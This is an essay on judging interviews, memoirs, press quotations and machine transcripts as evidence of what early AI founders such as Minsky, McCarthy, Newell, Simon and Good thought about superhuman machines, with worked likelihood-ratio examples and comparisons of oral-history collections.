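# Interviews, memoirs and press quotations as evidence of what early AI researchers thought about superhuman machines

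## The founders, the question and the kinds of evidence

Artificial intelligence got its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, and a small group of mostly American researchers built it into a field over the next fifteen years. Some of them said that machines would eventually match or outdo people at every kind of intellectual work. Writers on AI, usually relying on quotations, still argue about how seriously these researchers meant it and whether the prospect worried them.

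The quotations are hard to check. Many come from later books, which took them from interviews, memoirs and magazine articles, some dating from decades after the opinion in question. The technical papers of the period are little help. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts back to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how fast their authors expected the field to move towards human-level machines. The evidence is therefore mostly later testimony, whose reliability is hard to judge.

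A human-level machine can do the full range of intellectual work that an ordinary person can. A superhuman machine outperforms people at most or all of that work. The founders are the researchers who set up AI as a field between 1956 and about 1970, chiefly Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon, together with close colleagues and contemporaries.

### Who the people are

John McCarthy was a young mathematician at Dartmouth when he and three others proposed the workshop under the name "artificial intelligence". He later invented the programming language Lisp and moved in 1962 to Stanford, where he started an AI laboratory. Marvin Minsky, a friend from graduate school, had already built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets. The two men started the AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology "around 1958", as Minsky put it long afterwards in an interview with the Academy of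 Achievement.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked in Pittsburgh, at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and with the RAND Corporation. They came to Dartmouth for only a few days, but they brought a working program that found proofs in logic. They shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in 1975, and Simon won the Nobel prize in economics three years later. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who created information theory, was one of the workshop's proposers.

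I. J. Good was a British mathematician and cryptologist. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when he published his 1965 paper. The paper described a machine that would surpass every human intellect and design still better machines. Edward Fredkin was a computer scientist at the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, where he worked out how to make a small early computer serve several users at once.

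Pamela McCorduck was a novelist who taught English at Carnegie Mellon and knew Newell and Simon there. In 1974 and 1975 she interviewed thirty-six scientists for her book *Machines Who Think* (1979). SNAC's *McCorduck, Pamela* (2016) lists all seven of the men above among them. According to Carnegie Mellon University, she gave the transcripts to its archives in 1978, so a reader can in principle compare the book with what the scientists told her.

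### Four questions that look like one

"What did the founders think about superhuman machines?" is really four questions, and evidence has to answer each of them separately:

1. Possibility: did the person think that people could build such machines at all?
2. Timing: when did he expect them?
3. Value: did he think the result would be good or bad?
4. Control: did he think anybody should do something to keep such machines under human control?

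A press quotation can show that a founder was unworried without showing why. Suppose a founder had told a reporter in 1965, "Machines taking over? I don't lose any sleep about that." (The remark is invented.) He might have thought superhuman machines impossible, or expected them in two hundred years. He might have expected them by 1980 and looked forward to it, or expected them by 1980, disliked the idea, and trusted the off switch. A later writer might well take the remark as an answer on control and report that the founder saw no need for precautions, but the remark alone doesn't establish that.

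Real sentences from the period carry the same risk. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) quotes Minsky in 1961 on an approaching era "quite possibly dominated" by intelligent problem-solving machines. A modern reader may take "dominated" as a warning about control, but it could as easily mean that such machines would be the leading technology of the age, as one might say steam dominated the nineteenth century. The sentence is evidence only that Minsky expected problem-solving machines soon, and such machines need not be superhuman.

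Shannon addressed the question more directly in 1963, in a passage that Muehlhauser reprints. He asked what people would do if machines became smarter and started to take over, and replied that this problem was a long way off, if people ever had to face it. His reply concerns timing and expresses some doubt about whether it could happen, but does not show whether he would have minded.

Good can be misread in the opposite way. The abstract of his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He plainly thought it possible and wanted it soon. That doesn't mean he thought it safe, because a person can believe both that humanity urgently needs something and that it needs careful handling.

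Timing has a trap of its own. In a lecture of November 1957, long passages of which appear in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon made four predictions for the next ten years:

- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having aesthetic value;
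- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

Simon then added that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He gave the ten-year date only for the four narrow predictions. Running the two passages together makes it seem that he promised a human-level machine by 1967, which he did not do in that lecture.

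Control is probably the hardest of the four to document. A founder who wrote nothing about it may have rejected the worry, thought it premature, or never given it serious thought. The idea was certainly around, though. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists Alan Turing's 1951 conclusion that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

### Kinds of source, and what each is good for

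Contemporaneous evidence is a document from the time when the person held the opinion. Retrospective evidence is a later account of what the person thought. One document can be both. In 1977 a journalist quoted McCarthy as saying that AI would take "five to 500 years". The quotation is contemporaneous evidence of what McCarthy thought in 1977, but it is hardly evidence of what he thought in 1963. Muehlhauser looked for an earlier appearance of the line and could not find one.

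Good's forecasts show why dates matter, because they changed from one document to the next. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half (about thirteen to thirty years), provided it came within a century. In 1962 he guessed that the explosive growth of machine intelligence would come in 1978. In 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before 2000, and in 1970 he put it at 1994, give or take ten years. If he had written none of these four documents and had instead told an interviewer in 1990 what he "thought in the sixties", even the best possible answer would have merged these forecasts into one.

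Here is a rough ranking of source types, from strongest to weakest, for the purpose of learning what somebody thought at a given date.

1. A published paper fixes the date and the wording, and the author chose every word. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, even noted the occasion, a banquet address in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, and who delivered it. The weakness is that authors write for an audience. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, were asking a foundation for money when they wrote that a significant advance might come in one summer. The same proposal has a short paragraph suggesting that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, with no date and no comment on whether that would be welcome.

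2. A private letter also has a date and the writer's own words, and it may be franker, since no funder or critic is reading. For doubts and fears it can beat a paper. Letters are scarce, though, and they assume things that only the recipient knew. One that survives is McCarthy's reply of 1990, in the archive SAILDART (1990), to the people who had sent him a transcript of his own interview.

3. A recorded discussion preserves what people said under challenge. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce of Bell Laboratories that his general picture of computing was almost completely false, and Minsky offered bets on what an existing IBM machine could do with the right program. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, which is just what a historian would want to ask. The drawback is that people in an argument push their side. Minsky also said there that the IBM machine might be as intelligent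 as a man in fairly broad areas, given more memory, but he put "although I doubt it" in front, and a summary could easily lose those words.

4. An interview about the past can reach matters that nobody wrote down, and value and control are often matters of that kind. It depends on memory and on what the interviewer thought to ask. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy told how a symposium in 1948 gave him the idea of AI. He had supposed that the speakers discussed intelligent computers there. When he looked up the proceedings many years later, he found no hint of it.

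5. A memoir gives the author time to check such things, but the author also picks the story. McCarthy, in *The Dartmouth Workshop*, an account he wrote in 2006, admitted that he remembered well only the events that touched his own scientific interests. Few memoirists are so helpful.

6. A magazine profile may be close in time to the opinion, closer than any memoir. The trouble is that a reporter chose the words, or at least chose which ones to keep. *Life* magazine's 1970 article on AI is the standard warning, since Minsky denied having said the most famous thing in it.

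7. A second-hand anecdote is good for leads and for showing what people in the field believed about each other. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded his Stanford project in 1963 with the goal of a fully intelligent machine within a decade. That may be right, but it is one man's statement about another man's goal, twenty-five years on. Details decay quickly in this kind of source. A reminiscence in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* has the chess prediction nearly word for word, including the proviso about the rules, yet places it in 1956, in an inaugural address as president of the Operations Research Society. The printed lecture has it a year later, at a banquet.

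This ranking depends on how many years passed between the opinion and the record, and how many people handled the words in between. These criteria don't always give the same order. The *Life* article does better than McCarthy's memoir on the first but much worse on the second, so a reader who cares mostly about dates could reasonably swap them.

### How much a piece of evidence should move a reader

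The likelihood ratio puts the same idea in numbers. It is the probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

A reader takes the odds he would have given the claim beforehand and multiplies them by the ratio. A ratio far above 1 strongly supports the claim, and one far below 1 counts strongly against it. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds, however vivid the quotation.

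Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a certain researcher in 1965 expected a human-level machine within twenty years. A researcher who expected this had a 30% chance of saying so in a paper, and one who didn't had a 1% chance of publishing such a forecast anyway, perhaps to please a sponsor. The forecast is therefore 30 times as likely to appear in a paper if the researcher believed it, so finding it there raises the probability that they did from 50% to about 97%.

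Now suppose that instead of a paper there is an interview from 1990, in which the researcher says he always knew it would take much longer. If he really had been cautious in 1965, there might be an 80% chance that he would say so. But people tend to remember their earlier expectations as closer to what happened than they were, which psychologists call hindsight bias. By 1990 everyone knew that no such machine had arrived, so a former optimist might say the same thing, perhaps with a 40% chance. The ratio for the original claim is then 40 ÷ 80, or one half, and its probability falls from 50% to 33%. That is a real change, but a small one for a direct statement from the researcher himself.

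If both the paper and the interview exist, and neither makes the other more or less likely, the ratios multiply to 15 and the claim is about 94% likely, so the dated paper far outweighs the interview. If neither exists, the missing paper is only weak evidence against the claim (70 ÷ 99, which lowers its probability from 50% to 41%), because most optimists in this example never published a forecast either.

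Multiplying the strength of the evidence from each source doesn't work when one source copies another. Five books that repeat a sentence from one interview add almost nothing to the evidence from the interview itself, because they would contain the sentence whether or not it was true.

### The gap between opinion and account

Much of the spoken record comes from late in the founders' lives. After McCorduck's interviews, the Charles Babbage Institute, a centre for the history of computing at the University of Minnesota, recorded several of the same people. Its interviews include *Oral history interview with John McCarthy* (1989), one with Minsky (1989), and *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991).

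| Date | Event | Years after the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | 0 |
| November 1957 | Simon gives the lecture with the ten-year predictions | 1 |
| 1959–1965 | Good, Minsky and Shannon make dated statements about future machines | 3–9 |
| 1970 | *Life* publishes its article | 14 |
| 1974–1975 | McCorduck interviews thirty-six scientists | 18–19 |
| 1979 | *Machines Who Think* appears | 23 |
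| March 1989 | McCarthy's interview, Charles Babbage Institute | 33 |
| November 1989 | Minsky's interview, Charles Babbage Institute | 33 |
| June 1991 | Newell's interview, Charles Babbage Institute | 35 |
| 2006 | McCarthy writes his account of the workshop | 50 |
| September 2007 | McCarthy's interview, Computer History Museum | 51 |

McCorduck's interviews are by far the closest to the early years, and they are contemporaneous evidence of opinions held in 1974. But when she asked people about the hopes of 1956, they answered after the mood in the field had changed. The histories that Muehlhauser read agree that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how hard it would be to build a human-level machine. In a 1972 survey of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty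 years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later than that.

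## What the interview collections contain and what they asked

McCorduck started recording in 1974, just after the Smithsonian Institution had finished a much larger series of interviews about computers. Most of the other recordings date from 1989 or later. Their interviewers wanted to know how the computer came about, how the Pentagon spent its research money, or how one man's career had gone. Hardly anybody interviewed a founder to ask what he thought about superhuman machines, which limits what a reader can conclude from a transcript that never mentions them.

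### Who made the recordings, and why

The Smithsonian's computer oral history project began in 1967, according to Oswald's *Guide to the Computer Oral History Collection* (1996). The Smithsonian ran it with the American Federation of Information Processing Societies, an umbrella body for computing associations, which provided the initial funding. They aimed to gather source material on the development of the computer. Nine interviewers did nearly all the recording between 1969 and 1973, and one late interview followed in 1977.

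The interviewers mainly sought people who had built and programmed early computers, such as John Atanasoff and Grace Hopper. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell, Simon and Shannon are not on Oswald's list of names. Six people whom McCorduck later interviewed are on it: Paul Armer, I. J. Good, Leon Harmon, Nathaniel Rochester, Arthur Samuel and Joseph Weizenbaum. Good recorded his interview on 27 March 1972, two years after the last of his dated forecasts, so anything he said in it about superhuman machines would be contemporaneous evidence, but Oswald marks it as having no transcript.

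The National Endowment for the Humanities, a US government agency that funds scholarship, paid for McCorduck's interviews. According to the catalogue description in SNAC, an online index to archival collections, they cover each scientist's involvement in AI. Her thirty-six interviewees include most of those who wrote the early programs, several British researchers, and two of the field's best-known critics: the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. Her book's subtitle is *A Personal Inquiry into the History and Prospects of Artificial Intelligence*, so she had a reason to ask about the future as well as the past. Her collection is the most likely of all to contain direct questions about superhuman machines.

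The Charles Babbage Institute interviews belong to a study of the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), the US defence office that paid for most American AI research from the 1960s. IPTO was part of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). Arthur Norberg and William Aspray interviewed the AI researchers. SNAC lists a set of "DARPA project research files" under their two names and has an entry for a history of IPTO that Norberg completed in 1992. Norberg (2006), *Oral history interview with Arthur L. Norberg*, covers his years as the Institute's founding director, and Aspray was one of the interviewers.

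The interviewers recorded Minsky, McCarthy and Newell, as well as much of the next generation. Stanford University Libraries' *Charles Babbage Institute Oral History Collection* holds copies of the transcripts related to Stanford, including those of Edward Feigenbaum, who led work on programs that imitate specialists, and Terry Winograd, who wrote a famous early program for understanding English.

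The remaining recordings are single long interviews. WGBH, Boston's public television station, interviewed Minsky in about 1990, judging by his references to the current year. In September 2007 Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher and one of McCorduck's thirty-six interviewees, interviewed McCarthy for the Computer History Museum. In January 2011 the television producer Christopher Sykes filmed Minsky over three days for the website Web of Stories, which published the interview as short, titled clips. In one clip, *Developing ideas of intelligence in the 1960s*, Minsky talks for two minutes about how he came to write a long paper on machine intelligence.

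| Collection | Recorded | Founders and close contemporaries | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smithsonian | 1969–1973, 1977 | Good, Rochester, Samuel | Open to researchers; some transcripts online; some tapes only by arrangement |
| McCorduck | 1974–1975 | Minsky, McCarthy, Newell, Simon, Shannon, Good, Fredkin and others | Carnegie Mellon University archives |
| Charles Babbage Institute | 1989–1991 for the AI founders | Minsky, McCarthy, Newell | Transcripts online at the University of Minnesota; paper copies of some at Stanford, on 48 hours' notice |
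| WGBH | About 1990 | Minsky | Transcript online |
| Computer History Museum | September 2007 | McCarthy | Transcript online |
| Web of Stories | January 2011 | Minsky | Clips and transcripts online |

### What Norberg and Aspray wanted to know

*An Interview with John McCarthy* (McCarthy, 1989) runs to 23 pages, almost all of them about money, computers and buildings. It starts with J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of IPTO, and the beginnings of time-sharing, which lets several people use one computer at once. Aspray, the interviewer, then asked what Licklider's money was for, and McCarthy answered, "People, I suppose." Aspray also asked whether the money paid for graduate students, who else was funding AI, whether IBM's projects were as big as ARPA's, what changed when the Defense Department grew stricter in the early 1970s, and where the laboratory got its space. He never asked whether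 machines would surpass people, when that might happen, or whether McCarthy would welcome it.

McCarthy told Aspray about two early expectations that had not been met. He recalled that his first robotics proposal was for a machine that would assemble a Heathkit, a mail-order electronics kit, within a couple of years, and that nobody had done it even by 1989. He also said he had always expected his theoretical ideas to be ready to try on a computer almost at once, but that he was still a theorist. A historian of attitudes would have asked what else he had expected in 1962. Aspray told him that he still had time, and McCarthy went on to talk about who had shared the computer.

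Aspray was writing the history of a funding office, and his questions suited that purpose. The Charles Babbage Institute catalogues the interview under federal aid to research and the military applications of AI, which is a fair description of its contents.

Norberg's interview with Newell took three days in June 1991 and ranges more widely. Norberg began by asking where AI came from and why the groups in Pittsburgh and at MIT had approached it so differently. On that first day, which fills nearly fifty pages of the Charles Babbage Institute transcript, he also asked how researchers kept in touch before ARPA funding, which computers the university had, and how Newell's department spent its grants. When he asked why they had gone to IPTO, Newell corrected him, "We didn't go to IPTO; IPTO came to us." Newell recalled that Licklider had $300,000 of year-end money and six weeks to spend it, and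 wanted only a letter in return. Norberg did not ask that day about machines that might surpass people.

On the same day, when Newell reached his early work with Simon on logic and chess programs, Norberg pointed out that McCorduck's book discusses it. Newell said that it was a good book, and Norberg concluded, "So we really don't need to go over that." That was a sensible use of the three days, but it left the interview thin on the years McCorduck had covered, so a reader can't use it as a second, independent account to check against hers.

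The Institute's abstracts of the other interviews list similar topics. Minsky (1989), in *Oral history interview with Marvin L. Minsky*, described the MIT laboratories, research on expert systems and graphics, and how ARPA's attitude to AI changed with each new director. Patrick Winston, who succeeded Minsky as head of the MIT laboratory, discussed much the same subjects six months later in *Oral history interview with Patrick H. Winston* (Winston, 1990). The topics in the abstract include changes in DARPA's support and its influence on the design of projects. Saul Amarel had run IPTO himself, and most of *Oral history interview with Saul Amarel* (Amarel, 1989) is about the office, but he finished with his thoughts on where AI research was going. Winograd (1991), in *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, compared the approaches to AI at MIT and Stanford and talked about getting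 money from IPTO.

An abstract names the main topics of a conversation and leaves out the rest. In the Charles Babbage Institute's Newell transcript, for example, Norberg says he understood from Minsky that Minsky wanted to simulate intelligence and did not care whether the machine produced it in the same way as a brain. The abstract of Minsky's own interview doesn't mention this. If Norberg heard it during that interview (he doesn't say when he heard it), then the interview's 61 pages cover at least somewhat more than laboratories and money. The abstracts therefore suggest that superhuman machines were not a main topic in the interviews with Minsky, Winograd, Winston or Amarel, but they don't show that the subject never came up.

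Other people put broader questions to the founders. *AI: The Second Wave* (1987), a list of questions proposed for a two-part interview with McCarthy, opens with questions about how he defines artificial intelligence and in what sense computers think. Aspray visited him two years later. McCarthy was evidently available for such questions, but the oral historians had come to ask about other subjects.

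### Where machines as clever as people did come up

In the 1989 interview, McCarthy himself brought up human-level machines while explaining why IBM had dropped AI research in 1959. He said IBM thought "machines that were as smart as people and so forth" were bad for its image, and he connected this with the company's wish to make computing look familiar and unthreatening to business customers. He then returned to DARPA, and Aspray stayed on that subject.

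The passage is McCarthy's account, thirty years later, of what IBM's managers believed about their customers, and he introduced the point about public relations with the word "allegedly". It is not good evidence that the founders knew people were afraid of intelligent machines and dismissed the fear, and it has no bearing on what McCarthy himself thought about such machines. When he described the same episode in his 2007 Computer History Museum interview, he again talked about frightened customers, but he said IBM thought the word "computer" would frighten them, and he didn't mention machines as smart as people.

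McCarthy made the remark to explain why a source of money had dried up. In the same interview, he mentioned a much more dramatic fear to explain a gap in the staffing. He said Fredkin left Bolt Beranek and Newman because Fredkin had some idea that a third world war was coming and planned to move to the southern hemisphere. Aspray hadn't asked about anybody's fears. A worry about superhuman machines that never affected anyone's funding or job would have had no such reason to come up.

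Minsky said far more to WGBH. He expected desktop computers to do ten billion operations a second by 2000 or 2010, and wouldn't be surprised if that was enough hardware to do everything a human brain does. He thought the software might take another ten or twenty years, or less. He said small machines would have more capacity than the brain within a hundred years, and added that Moravec thought it would take forty.

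Minsky also described machines that learn how to learn. Past some threshold, a machine could try new ways of learning, keep the ones that worked, and "invent better ways to improve itself and so forth and just take off". This is close to the process that Good described in 1965, though Minsky presented it as the greatest breakthrough. He had a more modest danger in mind, that a learning program gets worse when it plays against bad opponents, as Samuel's checkers program did. He compared this with parents' fear that their children will pick bad friends.

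That gives a fairly clear answer on possibility, a loose one on timing, a hint of enthusiasm on value and nothing on control. Nearly all of the interviewer's questions are missing from the transcript. The passage about brain-sized hardware begins with "Oh yeah", so he was replying to something, but a reader can't tell whether it was "When will machines overtake us?", "Does that frighten you?" or a question about computer speeds. If he had been asked whether it frightened him, his failure to mention danger would be quite informative.

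Loose spoken wording can also mislead a reader who searches the transcripts for signs of alarm. Minsky told WGBH that in about 1960 his student James Slagle's program got an A on an MIT calculus exam and that "it was frightening". He seems to have been impressed rather than alarmed, since he went on to explain that the program was about as good as an average student and failed on some problems.

McCarthy again brought up the subject himself in his 2007 interview with Nilsson. Nilsson had asked him to defend the use of logic in AI against its critics. McCarthy answered that several approaches had raised hopes of quick success and all had disappointed, so human-level AI would probably take a long time and require new ideas, and nobody could say when those would come. He then volunteered that he had read the chapter on AI in Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a book that predicts superhuman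 machines within decades, and had found no sufficient basis for the optimism. Nilsson asked whether Kurzweil had any particular route in mind. McCarthy said no, and that if quick success did come, "it won't be due to him". They laughed about Kurzweil's hopes of a longer life, and Nilsson moved on to the founding of the Stanford laboratory.

When McCarthy and an old colleague discussed a book about superhuman machines in a 2007 interview, they talked only about whether its dates were credible. Neither mentioned danger. Two specialists might well leave it out whatever they thought privately, since each knew roughly what the other believed and the interview was about McCarthy's career. A newspaper reporter would probably have asked about it, which is one reason press quotations are worth having despite their faults.

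The Web of Stories clip is an extreme case. In it, Minsky discusses *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, the long paper that contains his ambiguous 1961 sentence about an era of problem-solving machines. In 2011 he described the paper as a set of research topics, such as recognising patterns and understanding the meanings of words, which his students then pursued for about ten years. He did not mention the new era, but he had only two minutes and was talking about something else, so nobody should infer that he had forgotten it or taken it back.

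### What silence is worth

If a researcher never mentioned superhuman machines, how strongly his silence suggests that he wasn't worried about them depends mostly on whether anybody asked.

Suppose other evidence suggests a 30% chance that a founder worried about people losing control of superhuman machines, and he then gives an interview. The table works through four ways the interview might go, using made-up but plausible percentages.

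| What happens in the interview | Chance if he was worried | Chance if he was not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that he was worried, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks, and he expresses no worry | 90% | 99.5% | 0.90 | 28% |
| He brings up superhuman machines himself, but mentions no danger | 65% | 99% | 0.66 | 22% |
| The interviewer asks directly, and he expresses no worry | 25% | 95% | 0.26 | 10% |
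| Nobody asks, and he volunteers a worry | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 90% |

When nobody asks about superhuman machines, worried and unworried researchers alike will nearly always say nothing about them, so a researcher's silence is almost no evidence either way. A direct question makes a worried researcher likely to speak, so silence after one is much stronger evidence that he wasn't worried. On these numbers, it would take thirteen interviews without the question to lower the probability that he was worried as much as one interview with it. The true number would be higher, because this calculation treats the thirteen interviews as independent, and a researcher who keeps his private fears out of interviews about research grants will keep them out of all thirteen.

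McCarthy's interview with Aspray belongs in the top row, and his conversation with Nilsson is closer to the second. I would be wary of drawing a stronger conclusion from the second row than the one given in the table. McCarthy thought human-level machines were probably far off, and he could have considered them dangerous in principle without mentioning the danger every time he argued about when they would arrive.

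The third row depends heavily on how candid the interviewees were. Someone who ran a laboratory on defence money might have dismissed the question even if it worried him. If half of the worried men would have done so, rather than a quarter, the ratio rises from 0.26 to 0.53 and the final probability from 10% to 18%. Short answers are a related problem. McCarthy wrote to Norberg after reading his transcript that his replies had sometimes been too sketchy. The letter is now on SAILDART.

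As the bottom row shows, if nobody asked a researcher about superhuman machines, his silence is almost useless as evidence of what he thought. A worry he raised himself is very useful evidence, because an unworried researcher would hardly ever volunteer one. Finding even one such remark makes it worthwhile to read fifty transcripts about funding.

None of these collections records a founder speaking in the early 1960s, so even a direct answer is either a later opinion or a memory.

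### Who is missing

Some of the most interesting people died before anyone recorded interviews with them. Turing, who concluded in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control, died in 1954. John von Neumann died in 1957. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in print about machines that would pursue the wrong purpose too well, died in 1964. Warren McCulloch, whom Minsky described to WGBH as the greatest philosopher of the century, died in 1969. At least two of the four had publicly raised the problem of control, so any count of attitudes based on McCorduck's thirty-six leaves out some of the people most likely to have said they were concerned. Newell, Simon and Shannon had also died by the time Nilsson interviewed McCarthy.

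Among the living, interviewers chose people who had made a career in AI. The Babbage historians had even more reason to do this, because they were studying a funder and so interviewed people it had funded. According to McCarthy, that group stayed much the same for years while the officials who supported it changed. The interviewees also helped to choose one another. In a single conversation, McCarthy told Aspray to see Alan Perlis, Woody Bledsoe, Nilsson, Rochester, Samuel and the executive officer of McCarthy's own laboratory. Such referrals are an efficient way to find witnesses, but they tend to lead to friends of the people already interviewed.

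McCarthy did suggest that Aspray consider talking to one opponent of AI, a philosopher from Canada who thought that it could never work. McCarthy called him "one of the villains" behind IBM's decision to drop AI but couldn't remember his name, so the interview contains only a description of an unnamed skeptic by someone who disagreed with him. Minsky didn't name the doubters he described either when he told WGBH that computer scientists had been AI's worst enemies, always telling the public that a computer was just a fast adding machine.

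This is how optimists could come to dominate the spoken record even if they did not dominate the profession. Imagine a hundred people who knew something about AI in 1960, half of whom expected human-level machines in their lifetimes and half of whom didn't. Say that 40% of the believers stayed in the field and became prominent enough for a historian to visit, against 10% of the doubters, most of whom went off to do something they thought would work. The historian then interviews twenty believers and five doubters. Four out of five of his witnesses are optimists, in a population that was evenly split. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

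Doubters also have less to say about human-level machines. Someone who thought in 1960 that the idea was silly may never have written about it, while people will quote a forecast that such machines will arrive in 1985, and interviewers will ask about it.

I don't think this bias is total, or that it applies equally to all four questions about superhuman machines. McCorduck interviewed Dreyfus and Weizenbaum, who were about as critical as anybody, though SNAC's list of her interviewees doesn't include John Pierce, who opposed McCarthy and Minsky at the 1961 panel. The selection mostly removes people who doubted that such machines were possible or near. Its effect on how much worry the interviews show is harder to guess. Somebody who expected superhuman machines and dreaded them might have left the field or stayed to influence it, and only those who stayed would be likely to turn up in an archive.

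### How to find and read a transcript

1. Search for the person and not the collection, because the same man may have recorded three or four interviews in different decades for different sponsors. SNAC is a reasonable starting point. Try misspellings as well. Oswald's guide has Weizenbaum under "Wizenbaum", and in the WGBH transcript Moravec appears as "Morivek" and the novelist Vernor Vinge as "Verner Vingy". Don't rely on an index alone, either. The combined index to the Smithsonian interviews leaves several of them out.

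2. From the catalogue record, write down the date, the interviewer, the sponsor and the number of pages. Read the abstract as a guess at what the interview contains.

3. Read only the interviewer's questions, from beginning to end. For a 23-page transcript this takes a few minutes, and it settles most of what one needs to know about the value of any silence. If the questions are missing, as in the WGBH transcript, look for places where an answer seems to respond to something, and treat any claim about who raised a topic as a guess.

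4. Now search the whole text for likely words: "smarter", "intelligent as", "human level", "take over", "control", "danger", "frighten", "worry", "robot", and the names of people associated with the idea, such as Good, Moravec and Kurzweil. Most of the hits will be useless. ("Control" in these transcripts usually means air defence or budgets.)

5. For each hit that survives, read at least a page on either side. Note who raised the subject, what prompted it, whether the interviewer followed it up, and whose opinion the speaker was reporting. Then decide whether it bears on possibility, timing, value or control.

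6. Record silences in a form that other people can use. "Not mentioned" is too vague. "Nobody asked, whole transcript read" and "asked directly, changed the subject" are both useful, and so is "nobody asked in the first day's session", provided that the note doesn't later turn into a claim about all three days.

7. Follow every pointer to a dated document. McCarthy told Aspray that his old funding proposals still existed and that Stanford's sponsored projects office had them. In 1991 Newell offered to find Norberg the proposal he had written in 1964. Such proposals would show what these men were prepared to promise a funder in the 1960s.

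## How spoken words become a transcript and a printed quotation

An interview usually becomes a quotation in a modern book in eight steps. Someone asks a question, the interviewee answers, and a machine records the answer. A typist or a computer program transcribes the recording, the interviewee corrects the transcript, and an archive releases it. Years later a writer picks out an excerpt, and a book prints it between quotation marks. The wording or the sense can change at every step, and a reader who has only the book can't tell where. Newspaper quotations go through fewer steps, with no archive and usually no correction by the speaker.

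### The question, the answer and the tape

An interviewer may supply the word that people later quote. Suppose an interviewer asks a founder whether the prospect of superhuman machines ever frightened him, and the founder answers, "Oh, now and then." A biographer could write that the founder admitted to being frightened, although "frightened" was the interviewer's word. If the transcript includes the questions, a reader can check who used the important word first. McCarthy's 1989 remark about machines as smart as people was in his own words, since Aspray, his interviewer, had said nothing of the kind.

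A recording can also miss words. Language Log's *Journalistic quotation accuracy* includes the case of Maureen Dowd, a *New York Times* columnist who misquoted the wife of a mayoral candidate. Dowd explained that her tape recorder had missed part of the conversation because the coffee shop was so noisy. Archive transcripts often mark such gaps with a word like "inaudible", but newspaper quotations rarely do, and the reporter may not have taped the interview at all.

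### What transcribers add and leave out

Transcription programs make stranger mistakes than human typists, who tend to keep the content and drop hesitations and small words such as "well" and "you know". Dropping them makes a transcript easier to read, but it removes the evidence that a researcher hesitated before saying he wasn't worried.

In 2019 Lex Fridman interviewed McCorduck on his AI podcast, the Lex Fridman Podcast. At least three machine transcripts of the episode, *Pamela McCorduck*, are online, and they differ in important places. Two come from a small and a large version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program, and another has time codes.

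| Passage | Small Whisper model | Large Whisper model | Time-coded transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCorduck on whether the field succeeded | "I don't succeed the field did." | "Succeed, the field did." | "Well, succeed the field did." |
| McCarthy's response to her plan for a book | "oh, mother, mother" | "oh, mutter, mutter" | "Oh, mutter, mutter." |
| McCorduck on working alone | "I was solo." | "I was so low." | "I was solo." |
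| Fridman on the computer scientist Donald Knuth | "I talked to Mr. Nietzsche." | "I talked to him recently, too." | "I talked to him recently, too." |

Just before the sentence about success, McCorduck had said that she finished *Machines Who Think* without knowing whether the researchers would succeed, and that its last chapter was wishy-washy. "Succeed the field did" follows naturally from that. The small model's version makes no sense, and a reader who had only that version might change it to "I don't think the field did succeed", which means the opposite. The reader could even find support for this change later in the interview, where McCorduck says that in some ways AI "hasn't worked out the way I expected so far".

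The positive version is much more likely, because it follows from the sentence before it and is unusual but real English. The agreement between two transcripts is weaker evidence than it seems, because they probably come from closely related programs that are likely to make the same mistakes. Both the large-model transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast and the time-coded one turn *The Futures of Women*, a book McCorduck co-wrote, into "that features women". All three transcripts spell her name "McCordick". The recording would settle the matter, and the time-coded transcript places the sentence between 7:11 and 7:19.

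Machine transcripts can also make it unclear who is speaking. The small-model version doesn't separate Fridman's questions from McCorduck's answers. The large-model version labels the speakers in one exchange "TK" and "RL", which are neither person's initials. The time-coded version marks a new speaker with a dash, but it puts one in the middle of an answer by McCorduck, where she says how hard it is for someone working on algorithms to think about the big picture. A reader who relied on the dash would attribute the remark to Fridman. Correct attribution matters because McCorduck also gives her account of the founders' motives in this interview.

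Researchers usually score transcription programs by their word error rate, which compares the program's output with a careful human transcript:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the human transcript

If McCorduck said exactly the five words in the time-coded version, the small model got one word wrong and added another. In an interview of 10,000 words, those two errors would raise the word error rate by 0.02 percentage points. That rate counts an invented "don't" the same as a misspelled name, so a transcript with a very low error rate can still reverse the meaning of the one sentence a historian wants.

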